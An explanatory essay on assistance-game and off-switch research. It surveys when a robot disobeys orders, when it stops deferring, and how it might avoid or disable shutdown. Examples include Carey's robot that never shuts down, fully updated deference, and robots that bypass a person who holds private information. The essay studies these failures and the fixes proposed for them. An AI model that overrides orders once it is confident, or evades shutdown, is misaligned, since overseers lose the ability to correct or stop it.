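Suppose an assistant books train journeys. On each trip, the fast train saves an hour and costs £20 more than the slow one. The person values an hour at either £30 or £10, so in both cases the right train is worth £10 more than the wrong one. The assistant starts with even odds on the two values, and the person orders the right train 80% of the time. Each order for the fast train multiplies the odds that an hour is worth £30 by 4, and each order for the slow train divides them by 4.

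After two orders for the fast train, the odds are 16 to 1 in its favour. If the third order is for the slow train, they fall to 4 to 1, so the third order has an 80% chance of being a mistake. Booking the fast train anyway has an 80% chance of gaining £10 and a 20% chance of losing £10, an average gain of £6.

An order is stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. If the fast train on the third trip saves two hours for £40, the wrong choice costs £20, and the same person makes that mistake only 6% of the time. An order for the slow train then exactly cancels the two earlier orders.

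Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person earns at least as much expected reward in every round as one that always obeys, provided it acts on the average of the weights given the orders so far. The robot can always choose literal obedience, but it picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs.

If the estimated weights converge to the true ones, the advantage approaches its maximum, the amount lost through the person's own mistakes. The robot's regret is then sublinear, although Milli and colleagues give no rate. The robot's rate of obedience falls to the share of orders that are right. In the example, the assistant ends up following 80% of orders and earning £2 more per trip than one that always obeys.

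The assistant can gain more by disobeying a worse expert, but it takes longer to learn the right answer. If the person ordered the right train only 60% of the time, the advantage would approach £4 per trip. But each order would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the assistant would need about 40 orders on average to become 95% sure of the right answer, compared with 5 for the better expert. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

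### Misjudging the person

These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. The robot could, for example, misjudge how rational the person is. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that an hour is worth £10 to the person, rather than £30, and the first two orders are for the fast train. If it knows that the person is right 80% of the time, the odds become 16 to 9 in favour of £30, and it books the fast train. If it believes the person is right only 60% of the time, the odds of £30 are 2.25 to 9, and it books the slow train despite both orders.

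Maximum likelihood estimation avoids this error. It picks the weights that make the orders most probable, without a prior belief about them. A wrong rationality number multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the robot still ranks the actions the same way and makes the same choice.

The maximum likelihood robot is also the most obedient at the start. It follows the first order if any weights would make that order the best action, as long as the designer allows large enough weights. A robot with a prior may overrule even the first order, as the assistant with the 90% belief does. If the prior is correct, however, the maximum likelihood robot loses some reward by ignoring it.

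Leaving something the person cares about out of the assistant's model does more damage. Suppose the person values an hour at £30 and would pay £20 to avoid changing trains, but the model includes only time and price. When the fast train involves a change, the slow one is better by £10. The person orders the slow train on 80% of these trips, and the assistant treats those orders as mistakes. If 30% of trips involve a change, 62% of all orders are still for the fast train, so the assistant becomes more certain as orders accumulate that it should always book the fast train. Doing so loses an average of £3 per trip, compared with £2 for an assistant that always obeys.

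In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out features that people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the maximum advantage over an always-obedient robot. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving some out.

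The robot can also test its model. During a trial period it obeys every order, but for each one it calculates which action it would choose if that order were its only evidence. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always choose the ordered action. If the robot often chooses a different one, its model can't represent what the person wants, and the robot obeys every order from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

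With only two trains, the test would not help the assistant, because ordering either one makes sense for some value of an hour. It could help if there were a third train that saved one hour for £20, while the fast one saved two hours for £40. No value of an hour makes the middle train better than both of the others, so repeated orders for it would show that something is missing.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes the test but still acts badly afterwards. The robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, and it picks the bad one whenever it chooses for itself. The person keeps ordering the good action, which the robot records as what it predicted. After the trial period, it performs the bad action forever, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

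Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that designers should err towards obedience for now, because the robots' models of human preferences are almost certain to be wrong. Disobedience also can't gain more than the person's mistakes lose, which is £2 per trip in the example, while the loss from a wrong model has no such limit. For a traveller with a broken leg who would pay £200 to avoid a change, an assistant that decides for itself would lose £57 per trip, compared with about £1.40 for an obedient one.

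### The off-switch game

An order to stop matters more than any other because a person may need it as a last resort. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has an incentive to obey such an order. The robot is considering one action but doesn't know how valuable it would be to the person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

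A perfectly rational person blocks the action exactly when its value is negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If the robot thinks the value could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than the alternatives.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the robot is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

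Neth then lets Alice's answer be wrong with a fixed probability. The same calculation gives these values for asking:

| Wrong answers | Unsure robot (booking at once is worth 10) | Confident robot (booking at once is worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 38.5 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 32.3 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

The confident robot stops asking once about 1.2% of answers are wrong, while the unsure one keeps asking until about 31% are. These thresholds assume a fixed error rate, which is pessimistic. A Boltzmann-rational Alice errs mostly when the hotel hardly matters to her, and the confident robot would tolerate an overall error rate of about 8% from her.

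Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a Boltzmann-rational person. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

σ²·s − |μ|·c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a person whose choice depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the off switch were triggered at random. A robot that is sure of its task and supervised by someone erratic has no incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

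A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies waits more readily but produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the incentive to defer fails

Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. When 2% of answers are wrong, the confident robot loses nothing by listening to Alice if it can still book the hotel after she refuses, but it would book the hotel regardless of her answer. The game was appealing because an uncertain robot would always defer, so designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences exactly. Once people can err, deference depends on the robot's prior beliefs about those preferences, and Neth thinks those beliefs are probably just as hard to specify.

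The robot's uncertainty also shrinks as it learns, and Milli and colleagues' theorem implies that its obedience falls over time. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against the approach of Russell's group. The loss of deference is harmless if the robot has reached the right conclusion, but the train assistant with a missing feature becomes certain of the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. If the robot can learn about the person's preferences elsewhere, it may disable the switch, gather that information and then decide.

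Carey shows how much harm a single programming error can do. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. These robots take the risky action regardless of orders, so the loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases. That lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the 2 a robot can gain at best. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

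If the designer hard-codes shutdown instead, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the point where the person could shut it down. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey leaves as an open problem.

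In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) change other assumptions of the game. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot that is told to shut down after its first proposal may stay on, do nothing for the rest of that round and propose something else in the next. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this incentive. Questions may also take time and attention. The confident robot in the hotel example gains only 0.5 by asking when Alice never errs, so it books without asking if the question reduces its payoff by more than that. Freedman and Gleave note that the robots in their examples usually fail cautiously, by pausing or seeking more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the person has just rejected.

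Sometimes the person can't correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, while a person who wants the second could place it at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. But if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second, it still considers the second more likely after seeing a block at the side, so it completes the second shape whatever the person does. The robot can avoid this error by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have placed the block on top, so a block at the side clearly indicates the first.

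### When the robot and the person see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a robot has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

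| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The robot gains by disobeying here, even though the person makes no mistakes, because it has information that the person lacks.

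Giving the person more information can make the robot ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the robot's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. A limited channel for messages can also make the robot defer less. But if the robot can report everything it sees, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. In the first example, that policy would be worth 2.

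Garber and colleagues analyse a single round with free questions and a rational person, and they don't know how common such cases are in practice. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether robots still defer to people when several robots interact. Competition could make them less likely to, since a robot that waits for approval may lose out to one that doesn't.

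Another response is to stop relying on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot five separate objectives in strict order of priority, and ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above the task reward. It proves that such a robot defers in the single-round game with private information, and proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation over many steps when the robot has learned its objectives imperfectly. This protection can reduce performance. In the file example, a robot that always asked and couldn't report the type of code would earn 1 instead of 1.75.
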